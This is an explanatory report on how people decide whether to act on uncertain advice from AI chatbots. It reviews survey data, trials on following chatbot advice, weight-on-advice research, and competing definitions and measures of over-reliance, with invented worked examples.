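# How people act on uncertain AI advice, and what informed consent can do about over-reliance

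## The decision to act on uncertain advice

Chatbots built on large language models (programs that learn from huge amounts of text to write replies in ordinary language) now answer questions such as whether a symptom needs a doctor, where to put a small monthly saving, or whether to leave a job. The person asking must then decide what to do with the answer, which may be wrong. Even a correct answer usually concerns an outcome no advisor can promise, such as whether a treatment will work for a particular patient. Psychologists, computer scientists, doctors and lawyers have each studied parts of this decision. Much of their concern is about over-reliance, which means following advice when the information available at the time gave better reason not to. People also make the opposite mistake of rejecting advice they had good reason to take.

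Most of the evidence on how to help people decide comes from medicine, where experts have long advised laypeople about outcomes that nobody controls. It is often unclear whether a finding from a clinic also applies to advice from a chatbot.

### Advice, information, instruction and delegation

Advice is a recommendation that the recipient is free to reject. Information contains no recommendation. "This fund charges 0.2% a year" is information, while "you should buy this fund" is advice. An instruction comes from someone with the authority to enforce it, such as an employer, who can penalize the recipient for refusing. In delegation, the person lets the machine decide and act, and chooses only whether to delegate.

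People distinguish between AI that advises and AI that acts when someone explains the difference. In April 2026, the polling firm Yonder surveyed 5,026 people with a bank account for *AI Consumer Research*, a study by the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates financial firms in the UK. Each respondent read about three versions of an imaginary AI service. The first reviews the person's accounts or policies and makes suggestions, but "you make the decision and take any action yourself". The second can also carry out the action, but asks permission each time. The third acts alone within rules that the user has set. The share who would definitely or probably use the service fell from 36% to 30% to 20% as the AI's freedom grew. Respondents saw the versions in that order and only read descriptions, so the exact size of the drop means little, but its direction is believable.

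The version that asks permission still counts as advice under the definition above because the user can say no, although acting on it now takes only one click. Real use blurs the other boundaries too. Among the 16% of respondents who already used AI for some personal finance task, 72% had it explain or summarise things and 61% asked it to suggest what they should do, so many did both. Delegating a task also differs from delegating a decision. In a 2026 pilot that Anthropic, the company behind the chatbot Claude, ran with outside researchers, Stanford University's Social and Language Technologies Lab found that people handed over consequential work, meaning work that affects others or is hard to undo, in more than half of the Claude conversations it analysed. Yet in nearly three-quarters of conversations, the person set the direction and Claude assisted. For example, someone who has a chatbot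 draft a resignation letter has delegated the drafting, but may have decided to resign without asking anyone for advice.

### How many people ask

Estimates of how many people seek advice from AI depend heavily on what pollsters count as advice, as surveys about health show. The research organisation KFF (2026) found in May 2026 that 29% of US adults use AI tools for health information or advice at least monthly, up from 17% in June 2024. An earlier KFF poll, described by the survey firm SSRS, found that 32% had done so over the past year, with 16% of adults asking about mental health. *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam, 2026) reports a Pew survey of 3,488 US adults in June, in which 34% had used a chatbot for at least one of eight health reasons. Several of those reasons, such as understanding lab results, are requests for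 information rather than advice. A quarter of adults used chatbots to diagnose symptoms, and 15% to help decide whether to see a doctor, which is the item closest to a decision. *Americans and AI 2026* (Pew Research Center, 2026) reports that 20% said they used chatbots for "medical advice" when Pew asked about it in those words in February. Together, these polls suggest that roughly 15 to 25% of US adults use AI for health advice in the narrow sense, and about a third for health questions of any kind.

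The figures for financial advice are lower, with one exception. *Where Americans and Canadians Turn for Financial Guidance* (Kemp) reports a Gallup survey run with Edward Jones, a firm that sells financial advice. Three-quarters of US adults had sought financial guidance in the past year, and 18% of those had used AI tools, which is 13 or 14% of all adults. The poll covered 5,075 people aged 21 and over between 20 March and 6 April 2026 (The Commercial Record, 2026). In the UK, the FCA's numbers imply that about 10% of consumers ask AI what to do with their money (61% of the 16%). The exception is in *AI financial advice is surprisingly good* (Vereckey), which quotes Taha Choukhmane, a finance professor at MIT, as saying that half of Americans use AI for financial advice. The article gives no source for that figure, and Gallup's is better documented.

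Advice on careers, relationships and other private matters is harder to survey, so the best count comes from a company's logs. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) used a model to search about 639,000 conversations from March and April, one per user, for those in which people asked what they specifically should do, excluding requests for objective information. About 6% met this definition. Of these, 27% concerned health, 26% careers, 12% relationships and 11% personal finance. The 6% is a share of conversations on one product whose users do not represent the public, so it is not directly comparable with the poll figures. As a rough comparison from the general population, Pew's February survey found that 10% of US adults used chatbots for emotional support or advice.

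OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, reports the largest numbers. In January, its *AI as a Healthcare Ally* (2026) reported that more than 40 million people ask ChatGPT about healthcare each day, and that one in four of its 800 million regular users do so each week. By late July, OpenAI was claiming more than 300 million people a week, according to *OpenAI上线ChatGPT Health* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家. These are the company's own counts, and they include questions about insurance claims and billing as well as questions about what to do.

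How often people act on AI advice is less clear. *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) describes a randomised trial of 2,302 UK residents by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. Participants talked with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, for 20 minutes about their health, career or relationships. Two to three weeks later, 75.6% said they had followed its advice. When an automated grader had rated the advice as high-stakes, more than 60% still said they had followed it. However, 59.5% of a control group, who had talked with the model about their hobbies, also reported following advice. The 75.6% figure therefore reflects many small or easy suggestions, and perhaps some participants' wish to please the researchers.

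The FCA's respondents seem far more careful. Depending on the product they were shopping for, 14% to 25% said they had followed the AI's suggestion, and 62% to 80% said they had compared it with other sources. But someone who compares sources can still follow the AI's suggestion, and people tend to describe themselves as careful shoppers. Neither study establishes how often people *should* have followed the advice, which depends on how good it was and on what they wanted.

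### Where the uncertainty comes from

A person weighing advice can be unsure about several things at once, and a single number or a confident tone easily hides some of those doubts.

Outcome risk is the chance that a benefit or harm occurs if the person acts, such as 3 in 100. It remains even when the advisor knows everything there is to know, in the way that a fair coin remains unpredictable to someone who has examined it closely. Doubt about the size of that risk is a separate matter. The estimate of 3 in 100 may rest on one small trial whose results would fit anything from 1 to 5 in 100. Advisor confidence is the advisor's stated or implied probability that its advice is correct: that it has identified the right illness, say, or that this person resembles the people in the trial. (Whether an advisor that claims 80% confidence is right 80% of the time is a question of calibration.)

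A major reason to doubt a chatbot's advice is that it may not fit the person asking. KIOS's *ChatGPT might give you bad medical advice, studies warn*, a US public radio report from 2026, describes an experiment in which Andrew Bean of Oxford University and his co-authors gave people medical scenarios and had them consult chatbots. Participants named the condition correctly about a third of the time, and only 43% chose the right next step, such as going to an emergency room or staying home. In one scenario, which described a life-threatening condition, a participant wrote of "the worst headache I've ever had", and the chatbot sent them to the emergency room. Another participant left that phrase out, and the chatbot recommended aspirin and rest. OpenAI objected that the experiment used an older version of ChatGPT. That is a fair objection to the 43% figure, and a newer model may ask better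 questions, but it still cannot use a symptom that nobody mentions.

Financial advice has a similar weakness. Vereckey describes how Choukhmane and his colleagues had 1,000 adults write their own requests for advice on saving and investing, gave the requests to recent models from OpenAI and Google, and simulated a lifetime of following the replies. The advice was good on average, but following the answers to women's requests left a simulated person with about 4% less wealth at age 60 than following the answers to men's. Around two-thirds of the gap came from differences in what men and women wrote. The rest appeared when the researchers labelled the same request as coming from a woman. The models may have been making reasonable guesses about life expectancy or income, or they may have absorbed a bias. Users who see only one reply cannot tell that they could have received a different one.

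### A worked example

The following case is invented, and so are its numbers. A chatbot recommends a preventive medicine. Over ten years the medicine cuts heart attacks from 100 to 70 per 1,000 people, and it causes a side effect in 50 per 1,000. Let *h* stand for how bad the side effect is compared with a heart attack, in the user's own judgement, so that *h* = 0.5 means half as bad. The medicine prevents a heart attack with probability 0.03 and causes the side effect with probability 0.05. Taking it is worthwhile when

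0.03 > 0.05*h*, that is, when *h* < 0.6.

So far the example contains only outcome risk. Of 1,000 people who take the medicine, 70 have a heart attack anyway, and for at least 920 the medicine neither prevents a heart attack nor causes the side effect. One person's bad result is therefore weak evidence of whether the advice was good.

Now suppose the chatbot is only 80% confident that the user belongs to the group that benefits, while the harm is the same either way. The expected benefit falls to 0.8 × 0.03 = 0.024, and the threshold for *h* falls to 0.024 / 0.05 = 0.48. In general, with confidence *p*, the medicine is worth taking when *h* < 0.6*p*.

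The table shows the net gain from the best-known version of each choice, measured in heart attacks avoided per 1,000 users, minus side effects weighted by how bad the user considers them relative to a heart attack. The last column shows the net gain if a free and perfect test could first tell whether the user belongs to the group that benefits.

| User's *h* | Take it, benefit certain to apply | Take it, 80% confidence | 80% confidence, test first |
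|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | +15 | +9 | +12 |
| 0.55 | +2.5 | −3.5 | +2 |
| 0.7 | −5 | −11 | 0 (declines) |

A user with *h* = 0.3 should accept in both cases and loses little if the chatbot doesn't mention its doubt. A user with *h* = 0.7 should decline however confident the chatbot is. A user with *h* = 0.55 accepts if the chatbot leaves out the 80% and declines if the chatbot states it. Only users with *h* between 0.48 and 0.6 change their decision in this way, so hidden doubt harms people for whom the choice was already close.

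Combining the 80% with the outcome risk gives a benefit of 24 per 1,000, which leads to the right answer for a user who must decide on the spot. But this single figure doesn't show that the user may not belong to the group, which a test can settle. The last column shows that the user with *h* = 0.55 would gain from having the test.

Doubt about the size of the benefit has a different effect. Suppose the tr
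 evidence makes it equally likely that the medicine prevents 10 or 50 heart attacks per 1,000. The average is still 30, so the threshold stays at 0.6 for anyone who goes by averages, provided the benefit is certain to apply to them. But the user with *h* = 0.3 would refuse if the figure were known to be 10 (where the threshold is 0.2) and accept if it were known to be 50 (where it is 1.0). That user has a reason to reconsider when results from a larger trial are published, but a test on the user's own body would not settle the size of the benefit.

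The arithmetic leaves out cost and inconvenience, and few people could say whether their *h* is 0.48 or 0.55. The correct choice still depends on *h*, which the chatbot does not have. A bare recommendation to take the medicine therefore relies on an assumed value of *h* for that user.

### Why consent

Doctors have the same problem. They know the odds better than the patient does, but the patient has to live with the result and knows how much each outcome would matter. Law and medical ethics address this through informed consent, a voluntary authorisation from a competent person who has been told, and has understood, what matters to the choice. In the UK since a Supreme Court ruling of 2015, and in nearly half of US states, doctors must disclose the risks a reasonable patient would want to know about. Older rules were based on the risks doctors usually mention. Informed consent is appealing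 for AI advice because, if the chatbot has to state the 30, the 50 and the 80%, the user can supply *h*, and someone with *h* = 0.55 can decline. It also seems to respect people's freedom in a way that withholding the advice would not. But medical consent developed around an advisor whom the patient can complain about or sue, and many users of AI assume that they have similar protection. In the FCA's survey, only 40% of respondents recognised that they had no formal route to redress if investment advice from a general-purpose chatbot went wrong, and 41% of those who already used AI for personal finance picked at least one remedy that does not exist.

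## How much weight people give to advice

A person accepts advice when they act on it or move their judgement towards it, whether or not the advice is good. Researchers measure acceptance in several ways, which can give opposite results for the same person.

### Measuring acceptance

Most laboratory studies use numerical estimates. A participant writes down a first estimate, sees an advisor's estimate and then gives a final one. The weight on advice is the share of the distance to the advisor's estimate that the participant moves:

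weight on advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

In the earlier example of the invented preventive medicine, a user guesses that it prevents 10 heart attacks per 1,000 people, the chatbot's estimate is 30, and the user settles on 16. The weight given to the advice is (16 − 10) / (30 − 10) = 0.3. The weight is 0 if the user ignores the chatbot and 1 if the user adopts its figure.

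The formula fails in some cases. If the user's first guess was 30, the denominator is zero and the weight is undefined, even though hearing the same number from the chatbot may have made the user much more confident. A user who moves only from 29 to 31 scores 2. One who reacts against the advice by dropping from 10 to 6 scores −0.2, though some researchers use absolute distances, which give this user the same score as one who moved from 10 to 14. Averages can also mislead. A mean weight of 0.3 might come from everyone moving three-tenths of the way, or from three people in ten adopting the advice outright while the rest ignore it. The second possibility is a real concern because *Seeking advice* notes that people combine their own estimate with the advisor's in only some cases.

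Yes-or-no choices are a bigger problem for weight on advice because there is no distance between answers to measure. The user described earlier, who considers the medicine's side effect 0.7 times as bad as a heart attack, should decline it even if the benefit is certain to apply. That user could raise their estimate from 10 to the advised 30, a weight of 1, and still be right to reject the recommendation. When people choose among fixed options, researchers can instead count how often someone switches from a first answer to the advisor's. For written work, they can compare the advice with the finished text, but for advice about someone's own life, they mostly have to ask the person later. Both weight on advice and switching require a first answer, and someone asking a chatbot about a rash usually hasn't written one down.

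### Discounting advice from other people

People tend to favour their own opinion over an advisor's. *Advice Taking in Decision Making* (Yaniv and Kleinberger, 2000) calls this egocentric discounting. The paper also describes reputation formation, in which people form an opinion of an advisor from experience, and an advisor loses a good reputation easily.

*A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* (Bailey, Leon and colleagues, 2022) provides the best overall figures, pooling 346 results from 129 datasets with 17,296 participants. On average, people moved their estimates 32% of the way towards the advice when the advisor's description suggested the advice would be poor, 37% when the description was neutral, and 48% when the advisor sounded expert or reliable. The description was the only factor that independently predicted the overall weight. Participants' age, gender and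 cultural individualism made no detectable difference. The main literature search dates from February 2020, well before ChatGPT, so the figures are a baseline and not an estimate of how people treat chatbots.

People may discount advice because they know the reasons for their own estimate but not for the advisor's. This fits evidence that people take more advice when a question is hard or when they know little about it. Another explanation is that the chance of bad advice worries people more than the chance of good advice attracts them, so they treat an average advisor much like a poor one. The small gap between 32% and 37%, compared with the jump to 48%, is consistent with this second explanation.

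Bailey and colleagues treat 50% as the rational benchmark, because the average of two independent estimates is usually more accurate than one. But half is the best weight only when the two people are equally accurate. Suppose their errors are independent and neither tends to guess too high or too low. If *s* is the typical size of the person's error and *a* the advisor's, the weight that gives the smallest error on average is

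*s*² / (*s*² + *a*²).

The table applies this to a person whose typical error is 10. The numbers are invented, and "typical" means the root mean square.

| Advisor's typical error | Best weight | Error at best weight | Error at 37% weight | Error at 50% weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 80% | 4.5 | 6.6 | 5.6 |
| 10 | 50% | 7.1 | 7.3 | 7.1 |
| 20 | 20% | 8.9 | 9.7 | 11.2 |

Discounting an equally good advisor barely increases the error here, since moving 37% of the way gives an error of 7.3 instead of 7.1. Discounting a much better advisor increases it far more. With a much worse advisor, splitting the difference gives a larger error than ignoring the advice, which would leave the error at 10. *Context of advice* notes that in experiments with expert advisors, even equal weighting counts as discounting because the expert is more accurate. Combining estimates also helps less if the two share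 their errors, as they might when a chatbot and its user have both relied on the same mistaken web page.

Discounting advice may also be a sensible habit that serves people poorly in the laboratory. *Behavioural responses to advice contexts* acknowledges that participants in these experiments would earn more if they took more advice. Outside the laboratory, however, trusting too readily can end very badly, and advisors are more likely to be trying to sell something.

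### Aversion to algorithms, and appreciation of them

Two well-known findings about advice from computers seem to conflict. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), in *Algorithm Aversion*, asked people to bet on either a statistical model's forecasts or a human's, for instance about how well business students would do. People who had seen the model's forecasts, including its mistakes, were less likely to bet on it than people who had not. This held even when they had seen the model outperform the human. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm Appreciation*, gave people numerical advice and told them it came from either an algorithm or other people. Participants put more weight on the advice when they thought it came from an algorithm.

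The experiments differ in ways that explain much of the conflict. Dietvorst and colleagues produced aversion by letting people see the model err, whereas Logg and colleagues generally gave people no record of the algorithm's mistakes. People betting on one forecaster also had to make an all-or-nothing choice, while people revising an estimate could move part of the way towards the advice. Logg and colleagues found that appreciation weakened when people had to choose between the algorithm's estimate and their own, rather than another person's. Professional forecasters gave the algorithm less weight than laypeople did, which made their estimates less accurate.

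By this reasoning, someone who asks a chatbot about an unfamiliar symptom is likely to show appreciation rather than aversion, because they know little about the subject and have probably seen few of the chatbot's medical errors. They may never notice one, since the outcome doesn't reliably show whether the advice was good. A lawyer who catches the chatbot inventing a case is much closer to the conditions that produce aversion. This is an extrapolation, though, because both sets of experiments used forecasts and estimates, not conversations.

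### The AI Security Institute trial

In the UK AI Security Institute's trial, 75.6% of people who had talked with GPT-4o about a personal issue said they had followed its advice, compared with 59.5% of those who had talked about hobbies. Luettgau and colleagues randomly assigned participants to the hobby group or one of eight personal-issue groups. Those eight covered every combination of three features, each switched on or off: instructions to the model that stressed safety, instructions to give specific and actionable advice, and access to personal information the participant had supplied. Of the 2,302 participants, 2,190 completed the follow-up.

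The difference between the advice groups and the hobby group is 16 percentage points, with a 95% interval of 10 to 22. Giving the model personal information, such as the person's demographics and answers about their problem, raised the share of people who followed the advice from 73.6% to 77.7%, with an interval from almost nothing to 8 points. Neither of the other two features had a detectable effect.

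People followed advice most often when their problem was moderately severe, but 62% of those who rated their problem as very severe still said they had followed it. Luettgau and colleagues also had a language model rate the stakes of the most important advice in each conversation, based on how consequential it was, how hard it was to reverse and how long it would take. They found no reliable link between the stakes and whether people followed the advice, and conclude that users do not rely on AI less when more is at stake.

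That conclusion is stronger than the evidence. The estimate pointed towards people following advice less when the stakes were higher, and its interval only just included no effect. Only seven participants had conversations with the highest stakes rating, so few that the researchers left them off their chart. It is also unclear which advice participants followed. A 20-minute conversation can contain a dozen suggestions, so a participant who was advised to leave a job and reported following the chatbot's advice may only have updated a CV.

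The advice did not improve well-being more than talking about hobbies did. Immediately after the conversation, the advice groups had slightly lower well-being than the hobby group, but the difference had gone by the follow-up. At follow-up, people whose chatbot had their personal information were doing a little better than those whose chatbot lacked it, but no better than the hobby group. Participants who followed advice improved more than those who did not, and this was equally true for advice about hobbies. Perhaps acting on almost any suggestion helps, or perhaps people who are ready to make changes both follow advice and feel better. In every group, about 6 to 8% of participants got noticeably worse on short depression and anxiety questionnaires, with no detectable difference between groups.

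The hobby group helps partly to check for bias, since participants may have wanted to please the researchers. If that wish raised both self-reported figures equally, the 16-point gap between 75.6% and the hobby group's 59.5% would remain. But it would be wrong to subtract the 59.5% as noise, because the chatbot also made real suggestions about hobbies, about 0.4 per exchange, and many are easy to follow. The gap compares two kinds of advice, so it doesn't show how often people act on a chatbot's advice compared with what they would have done anyway.

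The trial also doesn't show what effect a warning has. The researchers told participants in all nine groups that the advice came from a language model and that they should treat it with caution, so the 75.6% might have been higher without the warning, or the same. The trial also had no human advisor for comparison, which limits what it can show about algorithm aversion, the preference for a human's judgement over a machine's. Luettgau and colleagues report seeing no evidence of such aversion.

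Finally, the advice was unusually safe. A separate model screened every reply and had the chatbot rewrite any that looked harmful. Without this filter, the researchers estimate that 22 of the 2,302 participants would have seen at least one potentially harmful message. The trial therefore did not test how people respond to bad advice, though their high acceptance of screened advice about everyday problems is some reason to worry.

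### Personalisation over several days

*Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, tested whether a chatbot that remembers its user becomes more persuasive as it learns more. Participants talked to a chatbot about relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day on five consecutive days. One group's chatbot had summaries of the earlier conversations, another's had a profile drawn from a long survey, and a third's had neither. The analysis covers the 992 people who completed all five days.

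After the first day, both personalised groups reported lower uptake of the chatbot's advice than the group without personalisation. Uptake then rose in all three groups, and fastest in the group with survey profiles. The estimated slopes imply that about half of that group's initial gap remained on the fifth day. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that a chatbot may seem intrusive if it appears to know too much too soon. However, the memory group also reported lower uptake after the first day, when its chatbot had nothing to remember. The researchers acknowledge that the model's instructions for personalising its replies may have been responsible.

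In the final task, the chatbot suggested alternative uses for a household object, some of them impossible. Personalisation did not lead people to accept more of the impossible suggestions. The memory group may have accepted somewhat more of the plausible ones, but the researchers did not correct that result for multiple comparisons.

This doesn't fit neatly with the 4-point increase in the AI Security Institute trial. The two studies used different models and instructions, and the Google DeepMind participants reported their uptake right after each session, while the British participants looked back over two or three weeks. Together, the studies suggest that personalisation has a modest effect whose direction depends on how developers implement it. Repeated use may matter more, since uptake rose even for the chatbot without memory. However, that rise was not compared with uptake among people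 who used the chatbot only once, and the analysis excludes the roughly 10% of participants who dropped out, some of whom may have liked the advice least.

### Following and checking in ordinary use

Reported rates of following advice are lower outside experiments. Yun and Bickmore (2025) surveyed 297 people, recruited online, about where they look for health information. Of the 63 who had used chatbots for it, 30 (about 48%) said they had followed the advice and 12 (19%) said they had cross-checked it. Even if the 63 were a random sample of users, the true share of users who followed the advice could be from about 35% to 60%.

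The rates of following and cross-checking were both lower than for search engines, health websites, forums or social media, even though people rated the quality and trustworthiness of all these sources about the same. Yun and Bickmore take the low rate of following as a sign of caution, but that doesn't explain why people also cross-checked less, since cautious people should cross-check more. Perhaps many of them had asked out of curiosity and had no need to act on the answers or verify them. Most of the FCA's respondents did report comparing sources, but they were shopping for a product, and shoppers usually compare sources anyway.

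Chat logs avoid the problem of faulty memory, but they show only what people type. In *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, Biswas and Lin (2026) examined 368,644 exchanges in which a chatbot made a claim or recommendation that the user could have checked, and the user replied. A language model classified 28.7% of the replies as asking for support, questioning the answer or disputing it. Biswas and Lin count the rest as accepting, which means only that the user continued without a visible objection. Someone who opened another tab, found that the chatbot was wrong and changed the subject would count as accepting. The conversation itself often gave users little help in checking an answer. Nearly a third of the chatbots' answers used phrases that appeal to research, experts or some other authority, while only 1.33% contained a written-out web address.

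### Confidence in one's own judgement

People who trust their own judgement are less likely to ask for advice and less likely to take it. In *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI* (Colombatto, Rintel and Tankelevitch, 2025), 200 US adults planned four events, such as a staff retreat and a dinner party. Before each one, they rated their confidence in themselves and in AI. They could then click to see a plan written by GPT-4, and did so for 81% of events. When self-confidence was one standard deviation higher, the odds of clicking were about 80% lower. The odds were higher when participants had more confidence in AI.

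Self-confidence made much less difference once people had seen the AI's plan. The researchers scored how similar the wording of each participant's plan was to the AI's, from 0 to 1. The same increase in self-confidence lowered this score by only 0.03. More than half of the plans by people who had clicked to see the AI's plan scored above 0.8, compared with 5% of plans by people who had not. For this task, confidence mainly affected whether people looked at the advice. Planning a party has low stakes, though, and people may be more resistant to a ready-made answer about their marriage.

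Confidence has a clearer effect when people choose between fixed answers. Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, gave 27 people visual reasoning puzzles. Participants chose an answer and rated their confidence from 1 to 5, then saw the AI's answer and could change their own. When the two answers conflicted, each extra point of confidence cut the odds of switching to the AI's by about 42%. If someone had a 50% chance of switching at a confidence of 3, they would have a 37% chance at 4 and a 25% chance at 5. The analysis was exploratory and the sample very small, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

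Resisting advice when confident is reasonable if confidence is a good guide to accuracy. In the formula above, a person who is right to be confident has a small *s*, so the best weight on advice is low. The puzzle-solvers' confidence does not seem to have been justified. On their own they got 37% of the puzzles right, with an average confidence of 3.66 out of 5. They saw on screen that the AI had been right about 76% of the time, yet seeing its answers raised their accuracy only to 50%. They would probably have done better if they had followed its advice far more often.

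Confidence is also partly a result of taking advice. In a second experiment, Colombatto and colleagues randomly assigned 300 people to receive the AI's plans or not. Those who received them became more confident in both the AI and themselves. A regular user may therefore come to overestimate their own judgment on a subject after months of AI help with it.

### Reading an acceptance rate

The puzzle-solvers accepted too little advice, but accepting more is an improvement only if the additional advice is good. Suppose a chatbot advises 100 people, 80 of them correctly, and 75 of the 100 accept its advice. If all 75 received correct advice, the users rejected every error and missed only five good recommendations. If the 75 include everyone who received wrong advice, 20 people followed a mistake and 25 turned down good advice, even though the acceptance rate is still 75%.

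A single piece of advice can also help and mislead the same person. Colombatto and colleagues deleted one important step from each of the AI's plans before showing them to participants. In the experiment where people could choose whether to see the AI's plan, those who looked covered about 55% of the points in a model answer, compared with 27% for those who planned alone. But only 15% of their plans included the missing step, compared with 30% of the plans by people who didn't look. Participants chose their own group, so the advice may not account for the whole difference. Still, a planner who copied the AI's text would probably have had a more thorough plan but been less likely to notice the missing step.

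## When following advice counts as over-reliance

Many researchers say that people over-rely on an AI system when they accept wrong advice from it. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, give this as the usual definition, along with delegating to a system when delegation is undesirable. Counting any acceptance of wrong advice as over-reliance suits laboratory tasks, where the experimenter knows the right answers and can tally how often people accept wrong ones. It is a poor standard for judging people's decisions, because they could not know at the time whether the advice was wrong.

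Suppose a chatbot is right 80% of the time about whether a rash needs a doctor, while its users are right 60% of the time on their own. Suppose also that nothing in a reply shows whether it is wrong. A hundred users then do best if they all follow the advice, though about 20 will get wrong advice. Under the usual definition, those 20 over-relied, even though they had the same reasons to follow the advice as the other 80 and were just unlucky. People who follow a usually wrong source don't count as over-relying if it happens to be right.

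*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) points out a contradiction in how researchers use the definition. In many experiments, people with AI advice do better than people alone but worse than the AI alone. They would have scored higher by accepting all of the AI's advice, which suggests that they relied on it too little. Yet researchers find that most of the lost accuracy comes from wrong advice that people accepted, and diagnose over-reliance.

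It is better to judge the decision by what the person could have known beforehand, as the earlier definition of over-reliance does by referring to the information available at the time. Under-reliance is the reverse mistake. Reliance is appropriate when people follow advice that is likely to improve the decision and don't follow advice that is likely to worsen it.

"Available" should include what a person could easily have looked up. Ibrahim and colleagues mention lawyers who submitted a court brief with six citations that a language model had invented. A quick search would have exposed them, and the stakes were high enough to justify one. Filing the citations unchecked would have been over-reliance by the better definition, even if all six cases had existed. This definition is harder to apply than marking answers right or wrong, because researchers must work out what people could have known.

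### Trust, automation bias and dependence

*Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) distinguishes trust, which is a willingness to be vulnerable to another party, from reliance, which is acting on that party's advice. Someone with a sick child at 3 a.m. may follow a chatbot's advice without trusting it much, because nobody else is awake. Another person may trust the chatbot but ignore its advice out of habit. A questionnaire about trust therefore can't establish whether people over-rely.

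Automation bias is a tendency to favour a machine's answer because a machine produced it. It can cause over-reliance, but so can tiredness or a deadline. Dependence, unlike over-reliance, develops over time. Ibrahim and colleagues use "overreliance" for failures of judgement in particular instances, and "overdependence" for a pattern of letting the system replace one's own judgement and learning. People can depend on a calculator for years without ever over-relying on it, though their mental arithmetic may suffer.

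### Switching and holding firm

Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, proposed two measures for experiments in which people answer a question, see the AI's answer and then answer again. As *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024) restates them, they are:

relative AI reliance = cases where the person switches to the right answer / cases where the person was wrong and the AI right

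relative self-reliance = cases where the person keeps the right answer / cases where the person was right and the AI wrong

The table below shows 100 invented decisions. It is based on the assumptions that people keep their answer when the AI agrees with it, and that when a person and the AI are both wrong, they have made the same mistake.

| Before the advice | Decisions | What the person does | Right at the end |
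|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 50 | Keeps the answer | 50 |
| Only the AI right | 30 | Switches in 24 | 24 |
| Only the person right | 15 | Holds firm in 6 | 6 |
| Both wrong | 5 | Keeps the wrong answer | 0 |

Relative AI reliance is 24/30 = 0.8 and relative self-reliance is 6/15 = 0.4. The person would have got 65 decisions right alone and gets 80 right with the advice. The AI is also right in 80 cases, so the person would have done equally well by always following it. Keeping their correct initial answer in 12 of the 15 cases instead of 6 would raise the person's total to 86.

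Switching in all 30 cases where only the AI was right would also give 86. That requires relative AI reliance to rise by 0.2. The same gain from holding firm requires relative self-reliance to rise by 0.4, because there are half as many cases where only the person was right. A simple average of the two rates would therefore be misleading.

Reporting both rates shows when a change to the interface has only made people more compliant. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) compared explanations that show similar examples with ones that point to features of the case. People switched correctly more often with examples than with features alone, but they held firm less often than people who saw no explanation. Both effects had wide intervals, from about 1% or less to 25% or more.

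Both rates still rely on hindsight. The person in the table gave up nine right answers for wrong ones, and the rates don't show whether anything could have warned them. Researchers also disagree about what to measure. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) found 22 studies since 2018 that measured appropriate reliance objectively, and describes the measures as fragmented. It counts seven studies in which an attempt to improve reliance had a positive effect, five with a negative effect, and six with no clear effect. Twenty of the 22 studies used novices, so the evidence mainly concerns people with little knowledge of the subject.

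### Accepting too much, or accepting the wrong advice

Guo and colleagues define the reliance level as the share of disagreements between the person and the AI in which the person ends up with the AI's answer. They leave out cases where the two agree because there is nothing to choose between. In the table, the person switches in 24 + 9 = 33 of 45 disagreements, or 73%. Guo and colleagues compare this rate with that of an ideal decision-maker who sees the same information and uses it perfectly. People over-rely if they accept the AI's answer more often than the ideal decision-maker would, and under-rely if they accept it less often.

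They then split the lost accuracy into two parts. Reliance loss is the accuracy the ideal decision-maker would lose if forced to accept advice exactly as often as the person does. Discrimination loss is the rest, which comes from accepting advice in the wrong cases.

Suppose that careful reading would have revealed every error in the table. An ideal decision-maker would accept the AI's answer in 30 disagreements and get 95 decisions right. If forced to accept it in 33, they would also accept three bad answers and get 92 right. The person got 80 right, 15 fewer than the ideal. Accepting too often accounts for 3 of those lost decisions, and misjudging which answers to accept accounts for the other 12. Persuading this person to trust the AI less would recover few of the 15 unless they also got better at spotting errors.

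If nothing distinguished the AI's good answers from its bad ones, the ideal decision-maker would accept all 45 and get 80 right. Someone who accepted 33 at random would average 76 right, and would be under-relying. Accepting 73% of the AI's answers can therefore be too much or too little, depending on whether anything distinguished the good answers from the bad ones.

Guo and colleagues applied this method to an experiment by Bansal and colleagues, in which people answered questions from a law school admission test with an AI that was about as accurate as they were. Explanations of the AI's answers had raised accuracy when the AI was right and lowered it when the AI was wrong, with no detectable overall improvement. Bansal and colleagues suspected over-reliance. In the reanalysis, participants did accept too much advice, but this lowered their performance very little. Most of the loss in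 performance came from misjudging which questions to accept advice on.

The main estimate exaggerates how well even an ideal decision-maker could have done. Almost every case in the data is different, so the method in effect lets the ideal decision-maker learn from the outcomes themselves. Guo and colleagues report that their conclusions held under a more cautious estimate.

### How people and AI do together

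Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone, by about a quarter of a standard deviation (Hedges' g = −0.23).

In this comparison, a person who goes from 65 right answers to 78 with the help of an AI that would get 80 alone counts as a failure, despite improving a lot. The result therefore does not mean that AI made people worse. Martech Zone, a marketing site, misreads it when it reports that combinations did worse than "either working alone".

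Combinations of people and AI did better than either alone when the people were more accurate than the AI to begin with, and worse than the AI alone when the AI was more accurate. This is probably because people who know a subject well can also judge which advice to take. *When Combinations of Humans and A.I. are Useful* (Clark, 2024) gives the example of spotting fake reviews, where the AI alone was right 73% of the time and giving people the final say made the results worse. Those people would have done better to accept all the AI's advice, as would the puzzle-solvers in the study by Cohen and colleagues. By the better definition, such shortfalls suggest that people accepted too little advice, or the wrong advice, although they are often cited as evidence of over-reliance.

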